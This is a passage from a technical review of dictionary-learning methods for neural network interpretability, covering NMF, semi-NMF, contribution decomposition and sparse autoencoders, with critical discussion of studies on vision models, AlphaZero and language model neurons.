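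In their main human study, participants tried to predict a classifier's decisions on new pictures after seeing examples with explanations. Each participant went through three rounds of five examples and seven test pictures. Fel and colleagues divided participants' accuracy by that of people who saw the same examples without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. They compared CRAFT with ACE, an earlier method that clusters segments of pictures, and with six methods that only mark influential regions. Each concept-based condition had 22 to 32 participants.

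| Task | CRAFT | CRAFT without heat maps | ACE | Best region-marking method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a biased classifier | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Types of leaves | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Red foxes and kit foxes | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped a great deal on the husky task and a little on the leaves. None of the methods helped on the foxes, where people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation. ACE shows no heat maps for individual pictures, so the fair comparison is with the version of CRAFT that also lacks them. That version scored higher than ACE on every task.

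In another test, 36 machine learning experts and 37 other volunteers saw five crops and had to find the one that belonged to a different atom of the same class. The experts succeeded 70% of the time and the non-experts 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. After CRAFT split the atoms, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, but only the non-experts' improvement was significant.

These results show that people can use CRAFT's explanations, but not how much NMF contributes, because ACE uses clustering and also differs from CRAFT in how it divides the images and measures importance. The human studies did not include PCA. Fel and colleagues used PCA only when comparing Sobol indices with an older, gradient-based measure. Sobol indices ranked atoms better with both PCA and NMF.

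### A chess network

The parts found in these classifiers might partly reflect the human labels used in training. DeepMind's program AlphaZero had no such labels. It learned chess by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined its network mostly with probes for known chess concepts, and used NMF to look for patterns they had not thought to probe for.

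AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks, each of which outputs 256 channels for every square of the 8 × 8 board. As in a transformer, each block adds its result to a running total. AlphaZero then applies a ReLU to the total, so the activations stay non-negative and plain NMF works on them. McGrath and colleagues collected the activations for 10,000 chess positions, which gave 640,000 columns per block, and factorised each block's activations with 36 atoms. They displayed the codes as shading on the board, one shade per square, and published all 720 atoms with 50 randomly chosen positions each.

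They presented four atoms they could interpret. Two followed the diagonal moves available to the player and to the opponent. In the first block, these atoms covered only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right. This makes sense because each filter covers only neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to compute a long bishop move. An atom in the third block seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in judging exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for the current player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

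McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the atoms in the later blocks. They suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of atoms, that the activations for a square may no longer describe the area around that square, or that the atoms may represent something too complex to understand without tracing it back to earlier blocks. NMF gives no way to tell which explanation is right. Their probes recovered many human chess concepts from the network's activations, so a block with unexplained atoms may still contain information that people would recognise.

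Even the interpretations of the readable atoms are tentative. They held in most of the 50 positions shown, but the researchers did not intervene on the network. The researchers say that an interpretation is definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by changing the input. Four examples chosen from 720 are also little evidence of how many atoms are meaningful.

### Signed activations and unstable dictionaries

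Plain NMF is often unsuitable for the networks that researchers now want to explain. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared decomposition methods on several vision networks, including DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled pictures. Some of these networks have signed activations, so the paper used semi-NMF and convex NMF instead of plain NMF. In convex NMF, the atoms are non-negative combinations of the activations themselves. Size was another obstacle, because ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures give more than 250 million patch activations in DINOv2, and the usual NMF algorithms work on the whole matrix at once, whereas SAEs learn from small batches.

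Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same data with different random seeds. They measured agreement between runs as the average cosine similarity of matched atoms, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also measured cancellation, which is high when atoms that are active together point in opposing directions. The table gives results for DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms and codes that were 90% zeros.

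| Method | Variance explained | Agreement between runs | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.005 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.002 |
| Top-k SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 135.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.012 |

The top-k SAE reconstructed the activations much better than the NMF variants, but its atoms changed much more between runs. Fel and colleagues take its average agreement of 0.54 to mean that roughly half the concepts recur when the seed changes. The average would also be 0.54 if every atom had turned by about 57 degrees, so it does not show how many atoms stayed the same.

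Semi-NMF and the top-k SAE both have non-negative codes and atoms with entries of either sign, but their atoms cancel to very different degrees. Non-negative codes therefore do not prevent cancellation when atoms can have negative entries.

The relaxed archetypal SAE was designed to combine good reconstruction with stability. An ordinary SAE can place its atoms anywhere, including in directions where there are no data. An archetypal SAE builds each atom from real activations, by computing the dictionary as

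D = CW + Λ

The columns of C are 32,000 typical activations, which K-means selects in advance. Each column of W has non-negative entries that sum to 1, so each column of CW is a weighted average of typical activations. The relaxed version also learns Λ, a small correction of limited length. Together, these changes raised the agreement between runs to the level of semi-NMF with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

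Some of this agreement may come from redundancy. The stable rank, which is low when a few directions dominate a dictionary, was 141.6 for the top-k SAE but 5.4 for semi-NMF and 5.9 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. Similar atoms are easier to match across runs. They also seldom point in opposing directions, so redundancy would lower the cancellation score too.

Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects from a known set and checked whether any single latent could indicate that each object was present. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE was 95% accurate, compared with 83% for semi-NMF, 81% for the top-k SAE and 80% for PCA. However, the sets contained between 9 and 20 kinds of object, so if all kinds were equally common, even a latent that never became active would score between 56% and 80%. The researchers also gave every method exactly as many atoms as there were kinds of object, which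 nobody could do for a real collection of photographs.

### Factorising contributions instead of activations

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, argue that researchers should decompose what neurons do to the output and not how active they are. They call their method CODEC. Its simplest measure of a neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output,

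cⱼ = xⱼ · ∂y/∂xⱼ

where y is usually the network's highest class score. If y = 2x₁ − 3x₂, and the activations are 4 and 1, the contributions are 8 and −3. Both neurons are active, but the second one lowers the score.

Gradients at a single point can be noisy, so for their main results Melander and colleagues used integrated gradients. They change the input in ten steps from a baseline to the actual picture and add up each neuron's effect on the way. In the limit of many steps, the contribution is

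cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂xⱼ)(dxⱼ/dα) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. If all information passes through the layer, the contributions of its neurons add up to the total change in y.

In a convolutional network, Melander and colleagues sum the contributions over positions to get one number per channel. These numbers can be negative even in a ReLU network, which would again rule out plain NMF, so they kept only the positive contributions. Their atoms, called modes, are therefore groups of channels that raise a score together, and don't include evidence against a class.

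The modes come from an autoencoder with a non-linear encoder and a non-negative dictionary that had three times as many atoms as there were channels. The encoder squeezes each entry of the code into the range from 0 to 1 and sets everything below 0.9 to zero, so each mode is either off or almost fully on. On ResNet-50, the modes explained 85% of the variance in the contributions, averaged across layers, and the same kind of autoencoder explained 84% of the variance in the activations. Removing the non-negativity constraint made little difference to the reconstruction. Computing the contributions for 50,000 pictures took about four hours on one graphics processor, compared with three to seven minutes to train the autoencoder for a layer.

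Contributions had an advantage over activations when Melander and colleagues intervened on the network. For each ImageNet class, they found the mode whose activity correlated best with the class and removed the channels with the highest weights in it. For "black widow", they used the two best modes, and removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced the network's accuracy on that class while leaving other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across the 1,000 classes, eliminating a class required removing fewer channels with modes from contributions than with modes from activations.

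This is stronger evidence than the chess study or the heat maps, because it tests what the network does without the channels. But the comparison somewhat favours contributions, because CODEC uses the gradient of the output to build its modes, while the activation modes were built without any information about the output. Zhang and colleagues added that information after the factorisation through wᵀdᵢ, and CRAFT added it through the Sobol index. Comparing CODEC with activation modes ranked in one of these ways would show whether it is better to decompose contributions or to decompose activations and then measure importance.

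Removing channels had a weaker effect on a vision transformer than on ResNet-50, though contributions still identified the relevant channels better than activations did. Modes from activations correlated more strongly with the classes than modes from contributions did. But in the deeper half of the network, removing an activation mode's main channels from the residual stream harmed other classes more than the class the mode correlated with. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these channels may carry information about a class while lowering the network's output for it.

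## Semi-non-negative factorisation of language model neurons

Transformer language models do much of their processing in MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), blocks of neurons that handle each token separately. In most current models, these neurons' activations can be positive or negative, so plain NMF does not apply and researchers use semi-NMF.

An MLP turns its input h into a vector x of d neuron activations and adds

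Vx = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x_d v_d

to the residual stream. The vector vⱼ, the j-th column of the weight matrix V, is fixed for neuron j, and the activation xⱼ determines how much of it the MLP adds. In GPT-2, a model from 2019, xⱼ never falls below about −0.17, so the activations are nearly non-negative. Newer models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 compute each activation as a product,

xⱼ = s(gⱼ · h) × (uⱼ · h)

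where gⱼ and uⱼ are learned vectors. The function s stays close to zero for negative inputs and returns large positive inputs almost unchanged, so the first factor works as a gate. If gⱼ · h is 3 and uⱼ · h is −2, the activation is about −6. The neuron then subtracts six times its output vector from the residual stream, which is as much a part of the computation as adding it would be.

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to decompose a transformer's activations additively. It applied an NMF-based method to the embeddings at each layer, mainly to study linguistic patterns, and found evidence that concepts combine additively in the residual stream. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) factorised the activations of MLP neurons instead, and tested the resulting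 atoms by intervening on the model. Shafran and colleagues presented the study at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

### From activations to groups of neurons

The matrix X holds activations, with one row per neuron (14,336 for an MLP in Llama-3.1-8B) and one column per token. In the factorisation X ≈ DZ, each atom is a column of D that gives signed weights to neurons that tend to change together. The matching row of Z shows which tokens the atom appears in, and a researcher can use those contexts to label it.

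The atom can also be carried forward into the residual stream. Multiplying atom dᵢ by V gives

fᵢ = Vdᵢ

which is what the MLP adds when this group of neurons is active in these proportions. An SAE trained on the residual stream finds directions like fᵢ but leaves open which neurons produced them.

To find D and Z, Shafran and colleagues alternate between two updates. With Z fixed, finding D is an ordinary least-squares problem, because the atoms have no sign constraint. It has a closed-form solution:

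D ← XZᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The small number λ keeps the inverse well behaved. With D fixed, a multiplicative rule updates the codes:

Z ← Z × √( ([DᵀX]₊ + [DᵀD]₋Z) / ([DᵀX]₋ + [DᵀD]₊Z) )

The multiplication by the root, the division and the square root all work entry by entry. [M]₊ keeps the positive entries of M and replaces the rest with zero, while [M]₋ does the same for the negative entries and drops their minus signs. The numerator and denominator are therefore non-negative, and so is the new code. The numerator minus the denominator equals DᵀX − DᵀDZ, which is positive exactly where a larger coefficient would reduce the squared error. If X and D have no negative entries, the fraction reduces to the ratio in Lee and Seung's rule, and the square root makes each step smaller.

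Suppose there are two neurons, the atoms are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the activation is (1, 1). The correct code is (1, 2). A provisional code of (1, 1) gives a reconstruction of (1, 0). The rule multiplies the first coefficient by √(1/2) and the second by √(2/1), which gives a code of (0.71, 1.41) and a reconstruction of (0.71, 0.71). The squared error falls from 1 to about 0.17. The first coefficient temporarily moves away from its correct value because the first atom's negative entry was lowering the second neuron's reconstructed value. Further rounds bring the code to (1, 2).

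Non-negative codes alone do not determine the atoms, so Shafran and colleagues add a sparsity rule that narrows the choice. At each training step, they keep the 1% of entries in each atom with the largest absolute values (5% for GPT-2, which has fewer neurons) and set the rest to zero. In Llama, this "winner-take-all" step leaves about 143 neurons per atom, so a dictionary of 100 atoms has about 14,300 non-zero entries, roughly one for each neuron in the layer. Because related atoms share neurons, many other neurons must appear in no atom, and the reconstruction sets their activations to zero.

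According to the appendix, the codes start as random numbers between 0 and 1, and the atoms start as draws from a normal distribution. The main text swaps these two distributions, but the appendix must be right, because a multiplicative update rule would keep a negative code negative.

In the tests below, initialising from K-means or from the singular vectors of X gave scores on Llama similar to those from random initialisation. The main benefit was speed, with an average of 1,484 iterations for K-means and 2,474 for singular vectors, compared with 3,325 for random numbers. Dictionaries with different atoms can have the same average score, so this comparison provides little evidence about identifiability.

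### Detecting and steering concepts

Shafran and colleagues trained their dictionaries on only 200 sentences. They picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences for each. They then ran semi-NMF with 100, 200, 300 and 400 atoms on the activations these sentences produced in several layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small.

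The detection test measures whether an atom responds to the concept in its label. GPT-4o-mini wrote the label from the contexts in which the atom's coefficient was highest, then wrote five new sentences that expressed the concept and five that did not. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the atom and any token's activation. The score is

log(average for the concept sentences / average for the neutral sentences)

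A score of zero means the atom does not distinguish the two sets. If the average similarities are 0.30 and 0.15, the score is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

More than 75% of the atoms scored above zero in most layers and models. The labels included the word "resonate", establishing or implementing something, and historical documents. With 100 atoms, the average score in Llama was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. Shafran and colleagues suggest that activations in the first layer mix fewer concepts because they have passed through less attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Using more atoms usually raised the scores, though not in layer 12 of Gemma.

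A score above zero requires only that the atom resemble the concept sentences slightly more than it resembles unrelated ones. The test also does not use the non-negative codes, because cosine similarity is a linear measurement followed by a rescaling. The codes helped to choose the atoms and their labels, but the score can't show that non-negative codes measure a concept's presence better than signed codes would.

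For the steering test, the researchers gave the model the prompt "I think that" and amplified one atom while the model wrote a continuation. They tried both signs of the atom at seven strengths, set by how far the intervention shifted the model's output distribution. They generated eight continuations for each combination, or 112 per atom. GPT-4o-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 2 for the concept (c) and for fluency (f). The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2cf / (c + f), which is zero if either score is zero. For each atom, the researchers kept the best combination of strength and sign.

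They compared semi-NMF with three alternatives:

- **Released SAEs.** These were 100 random latents per layer from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, two public collections of SAEs trained on MLP outputs.
- **Small SAEs.** These had 100 latents and learned from the same 200 sentences as semi-NMF.
- **Difference-in-means.** This method subtracts the average activation on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about a concept. It is supervised, because someone has to name the concept beforehand.

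Semi-NMF had higher steering scores than both kinds of SAE in every layer the researchers tested, and it often matched or beat difference-in-means. The scores were still modest. Out of a possible 2, semi-NMF's average on Llama was 0.10 in the first layer, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in the last layer. The first layer had the worst steering score even though it had the best detection score. Shafran and colleagues attribute the low score to poor fluency, because a change made in an early layer spreads through all the later ones.

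The scores make the comparison with SAEs look more decisive than it is. SAEs normally learn from millions or billions of tokens. When they were trained on only 200 sentences, weak sparsity penalties produced latents that were active too often, and strong ones produced many that were never active. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 SAEs to find usable settings, but they acknowledge that the small data set made training unstable. The released SAEs had plenty of training data, but their latents cover general text, and a random sample may include obscure ones that are hard to label or steer, whereas the semi-NMF atoms came from sentences written to express clear concepts. The results therefore support semi-NMF for small, focused data sets. No benchmark in the study used more than 400 atoms, and the researchers leave open whether the method scales to thousands.

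GPT-4o-mini wrote the training sentences, the labels and the test sentences, and also judged the steering. Its scores agreed well with human scores on 50 examples (a rank correlation of 0.8), which supports its judging but not the other steps. In the later layers, the labels came from the tokens that a direction raises or lowers most in the output, so steering with that direction should produce text that fits the label, whichever method found the direction.

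None of these tests isolates the effect of non-negative codes. Shafran and colleagues left out PCA because earlier studies had found it worse than SAEs at steering, and semi-NMF differs from their SAEs in encoder, sparsity rule and scale. They varied only one constraint, the number of neurons per atom. Keeping 1% of neurons gave better steering than 5% or 10% in all five Llama layers they tried. For detection, 10% was best in four of six layers, so their conclusion that 1% is optimal for both tasks is too strong.

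### Shared and exclusive neurons for the days of the week

Comparing the atoms' neuron lists can show how related concepts overlap. Shafran and colleagues found that the atoms for the seven days of the week shared many neurons with each other but few with randomly chosen atoms. Saturday and Sunday overlapped more with each other than with the other five days.

They then tested the neurons' effects in GPT-2 Large with the same prompt, "I think that". They amplified either the neurons shared by all seven atoms or the neurons exclusive to one day, and measured how much the logit of each day's name changed. A logit is the score from which a language model computes a token's probability.

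| Neurons amplified | Change for the matching day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared by all seven | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |

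The shared neurons raised every day by a similar amount, and each exclusive group raised its own day most. Of the 42 effects of exclusive neurons on other days, 40 were negative. The exceptions were Thursday's neurons, which raised Wednesday by 0.6, and Saturday's, which raised Sunday by 0.7. Both pairs are neighbouring days, which fits the circular layout other researchers have found for weekdays in GPT-2, though two small effects are weak evidence for it.

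This result is more informative than the steering scores because it doesn't depend on a judge and covers a whole pattern of predicted effects. The logits also show that Tuesday's exclusive neurons favour Tuesday mostly by lowering the logits of the other six days, which works because probabilities depend on differences between logits. The evidence for the shared neurons is less complete because the measurements cover only the names of days. If these neurons also raised the logits of many unrelated words by 5 or 6, they would not represent "day of the week" in particular.

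Shafran and colleagues looked for similar hierarchies by factorising the dictionary itself. They started with 400 atoms from sentences about time and used semi-NMF to reduce them to 200, then 100, then 50. In GPT-2 Small, atoms for single days merged into atoms for the weekend or the middle of the week, then into one for days in general. This is the reverse of feature splitting, in which one latent of a small SAE corresponds to several in a larger one.

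To see whether such hierarchies appear in the model's behaviour, they repeated the procedure on 873 sentences about objects and their parts or kinds. For each broad atom, they measured the share of tokens promoted by its narrower atoms that it also promoted. This was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and almost zero for atoms paired at random. They conclude that the hierarchy comes from the model rather than the method. But the second factorisation approximates each narrow atom as a non-negative sum of broad ones, so a narrow atom contains a positive amount of its broad atom by construction. That alone would produce some overlap in their effects, and random pairs do not control for it.

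### What the signs mean

The non-negative codes of semi-NMF guarantee less than the constraints in Lee and Seung's face experiment. A latent can only add its atom, but the atom may lower the activations of some neurons, and the neurons' output vectors may lower the logits of some tokens. An atom can therefore suppress tokens without having negative entries. GPT-2's activations barely go below zero, so the suppression in the weekday experiment probably comes from the output vectors.

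Negative entries also make zeros less informative than they are in photographs. For example, if the atoms (3, 1) and (−3, 1) both have a coefficient of 1, the activation is (0, 2). The first neuron's activation is zero even though both atoms have large entries for it, whereas under NMF a zero would rule out every atom with a nonzero entry for that neuron. Fel and colleagues measured very little of this cancellation in DINOv2, but language models may differ.

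The steering test also tried both signs of every atom and kept the better one. A good score may therefore come from subtracting an atom, which the factorisation never does. Such an atom appears in text about a concept, but adding it during steering makes the concept less likely, so it would be misleading to call the atom part of the concept.

One remedy is to treat the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate quantities. An activation of −6 becomes the pair (0, 6), and an activation of 4 becomes (4, 0). This doubles the number of rows in X but removes all the negative numbers, so plain NMF would apply. It would also rule out the cancellation in the example, because each pair contains at least one zero, and in an exact factorisation no active atom could contribute to that side of the neuron. The drawback is that a neuron's two sides would look unrelated even if they represent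 opposites, such as past and future.

### Reading the two signs of a neuron separately

Recent work on single neurons suggests that this split matches how language models use them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons in modern networks are understandable if one reads each neuron's positive and negative activations, its two "poles", separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability scale in 2023.

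Cammarata attributes much of the earlier confusion to neurons that branch out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Its inputs look arbitrary to anyone who has not followed this history. The essay is informal, and Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the minimum activation counted and on what one regards as a single job. A generous observer can find a common theme in many lists of inputs. The 90% is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

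*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) avoids part of this problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. Its example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two contexts with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. An analysis that ignored negative activations would miss this effect.

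In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This does not confirm Cammarata's figure, because the two studies count different things. Shone and Dunlap would not count a neuron that contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, though a strict reader would say it has two functions.

Both signs also matter for predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. They found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected groups to zero, the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This fits the winner-take-all rule in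 semi-NMF, which also keeps extremes of both signs, although it selects neurons once for each atom, while Tigges and colleagues selected them for each token.

Other models are less sparse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons a model had to keep fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold, so a complete account of one prediction is longer for a larger model, even if every neuron is readable.

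These findings weaken the usual reason for decomposing activations, which is that individual neurons are uninterpretable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. But a concept can involve many neurons even if each of them is interpretable. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. Similarly, some of the weekday neurons represent days in general and others represent a particular day. Semi-NMF is still useful for finding such groups, and it can do so without anyone naming the concept first.

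It is less clear whether the groups steer better than their members. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that single neurons, selected by what activates them and what they add to the output, steer a model about as well as trained methods. Their scores are not comparable with those for semi-NMF because Shafran and colleagues used different tests. Researchers could compare groups and single neurons directly by steering with each semi-NMF atom and then with its strongest neuron alone, keeping the sign that neuron has in the atom.

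## Sparse autoencoders and the case for linear reconstruction

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) share semi-NMF's non-negative codes and linear decoder but have far more atoms. Semi-NMF dictionaries for language models have had a few hundred, whereas the largest SAE trained on GPT-4 has 16 million. A linear decoder is appealing because raising a latent by one unit always adds the same vector to the reconstruction, whatever else is active, so a researcher can describe a latent once and use that description whenever it is active. If the linear representation hypothesis is true, this simplicity does not make the reconstruction less accurate.

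### Semi-NMF with a learned shortcut

Replacing an SAE's encoder with an optimiser that finds the best code for each activation would give semi-NMF with a constant term b, a sparsity penalty and, usually, more atoms than dimensions. The penalty is essential with so many atoms. For example, the atoms (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can reconstruct every two-dimensional activation exactly with non-negative weights, so an exact fit gives no information about the data. An SAE therefore has to rely on sparsity for the constraint that NMF gets from non-negative data and atoms.

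The other difference is the trained encoder, which computes the code in one pass. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over all the activations it later processes. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an amortised solution to a sparse coding problem. The amortisation gap is the loss in quality from using the encoder's code instead of the best code for the same atoms.

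### What a one-pass encoder gets wrong

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the amortisation gap cannot be zero if there are more atoms than dimensions and any two or more atoms can be active together. This holds even when an optimiser could recover every code exactly.

For some dictionaries, an SAE encoder cannot compute the correct weights for every activation. One example is the dictionary with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), where at most two atoms are active at once. The activation (1, 4) has the code (1, 4, 0), and (−3, −4) has the code (1, 0, 4). The correct weight on the first atom is x₁ when the first and second atoms are active, but x₁ − x₂ when the first and third are. An SAE latent has the same value w · x + c whenever it is active, and this function cannot equal both x₁ and x₁ −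 x₂. An optimiser avoids this problem because it can determine which atoms are active before setting their weights.

A weak encoder can also lead to worse atoms, since the decoder learns from the encoder's codes. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared SAEs with FISTA, an iterative optimisation algorithm, on simulated data with known codes. With enough dimensions, FISTA's codes correlated almost perfectly with the true ones, but the SAEs' correlations stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 regardless of dimension. FISTA still did worse with the SAEs' atoms than when it learned its own, so the SAEs' errors came partly from their atoms.

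O'Neill and colleagues found that encoders with more layers can give more interpretable latents for GPT-2 activations. However, Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder because a stronger one may recover information that the network itself cannot access.

### How many features a layer can hold

Reading features linearly requires more dimensions than reading them non-linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* assumes that a layer stores m features as x = Dz, with at most k active at once, and bounds the number of dimensions d the layer needs. If z is recovered by optimisation, which is non-linear, then d on the order of k log(m/k) is enough. If each feature is estimated with a single dot product w · x, then d on the order of k² log m is enough, and d must be at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the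 dimensions needed for non-linear reading, but nearly quadruples them for linear reading.

The k² comes from interference. The estimate of feature i is

wᵢ · x = zᵢ(wᵢ · dᵢ) + Σⱼ zⱼ(wᵢ · dⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other active features. In the worst case these unwanted terms all have the same sign, so each overlap wᵢ · dⱼ must be smaller than the permitted error divided by k. Random directions in d dimensions have overlaps of up to about √(log m / d), so d must grow with k². The lower bound shows that no cleverer arrangement of directions does much better.

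To store 131,072 features with errors below ½, the proof's random construction needs about 190k² dimensions, which is about 3,000 for k = 4 but nearly 200,000 for k = 32. Current language models have thousands of dimensions per layer. But these figures are for the worst case, and on ordinary inputs many of the unwanted terms cancel.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the dot product does not improve the lower bound, so the limit applies to the latents of a ReLU SAE and to the neurons in the network's next layer. This is a good argument for the simple encoder, because if features are packed too densely for the SAE to decode, a single neuron can't decode them either. Several layers together might still decode them, and the proof does not cover that case.

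The bounds also allow the number of features, m, to grow exponentially with d for a fixed k. They allow the vector wᵢ that detects a feature to point in a very different direction from the atom dᵢ that represents it, so it is a mistake to ask whether an SAE's encoder or decoder weights give the feature's "true" direction.

### The atomic theory and its conditions

A layer's capacity does not show that its atoms are unique. Peng and colleagues address uniqueness with a theorem at the core of what they call the atomic theory. They postulate that every activation is an exact non-negative sum of at most K sufficiently different atoms, and the theorem then rules out any other dictionary of the same size and sparsity.

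The theorem also requires that, for every set of K atoms, the inputs mix those atoms in so many proportions that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the mixtures. Suppose K is 2 and two of the atoms are "tree" and "sidewalk". If every input with both contained exactly twice as much "tree" as "sidewalk", one atom for the combination could replace the pair on those inputs. This richness condition excludes that case, and any other case where the ratio takes only finitely many values.

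No real model can strictly satisfy the condition, because it requires infinitely many inputs for every combination of K atoms, including combinations that make no sense together. A model accepts only texts of limited length, and there are finitely many of those. The condition is best seen as an idealisation, much like Donoho and Stodden's requirement that the images contain every combination of positions. The theorem's proof is reliable, because Peng and colleagues checked their theoretical results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

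Real SAEs are also smaller than the supposed dictionary and reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' recovery principle covers this case. They explain it with the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and has to describe each scene with a small vocabulary. The word "sidewalktree" would save space, but describing a tree on its own would then also require a word such as "nosidewalk". These two words would take up as much of the vocabulary as "tree" and "sidewalk" but make descriptions longer. Non-negative codes make the problem worse. If s is the vector for "sidewalk" and t is the vector for "tree", the new words are s + t and −s. A tree alone is their sum, but a sidewalk alone would need a negative weight on −s.

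The formal result says that an SAE with m atoms recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs in which atom i is active, the atoms are in order of frequency, and C is a constant. An atom must be common compared with everything the SAE has no room for. The SAE must also have the right sparsity and come close to the lowest possible error, and any two atoms must sometimes occur apart.

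This guarantee is weak. If the frequencies fall off as 1/i², it covers on the order of √m atoms, up to an unknown constant. For an SAE with 4,096 atoms, √m is 64. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and found that SAEs recovered many more atoms in simulations.

### Tests on two embedding models

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained top-k SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on about 90 million texts. The activations came from gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions). They paired atoms one to one between SAEs and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. They called an atom persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE. They also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with new random seeds.

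| Atoms in the SAE | Persistent atoms, Gemini | Persistent atoms, Nemotron | Matches with another seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The paper's headline figure comes from the 4,096-atom dictionary, which has the highest persistent share of the three sizes in the table. But even 39% is far above chance, because random directions in 3,072 dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity as high as 0.7. More common latents were also more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts.

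Simulated data provide a stricter comparison. When Peng and colleagues generated data that fitted their postulate and set the SAEs to the right sparsity, about 95% of latents had persistent activation patterns at a matching threshold of 0.8. On the real embeddings, the share was 60–66% for SAEs with 4,096 atoms, even at a looser threshold of 0.7. The shortfall could come from the wrong sparsity, a longer tail of rare atoms, or embeddings that are not exactly sparse sums.

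The comparison across training data used SAEs with 16,384 atoms and split the data sets once at random and once by whether they drew on Wikipedia. The SAEs shared far more atoms than the PCA dictionaries did (PCA's median was 1%), but PCA is an easy baseline to beat here because, when several directions have similar variance, a small change in the data can rotate its components a long way within the space those directions span. A comparison with K-means or semi-NMF would show more clearly what sparsity contributes.

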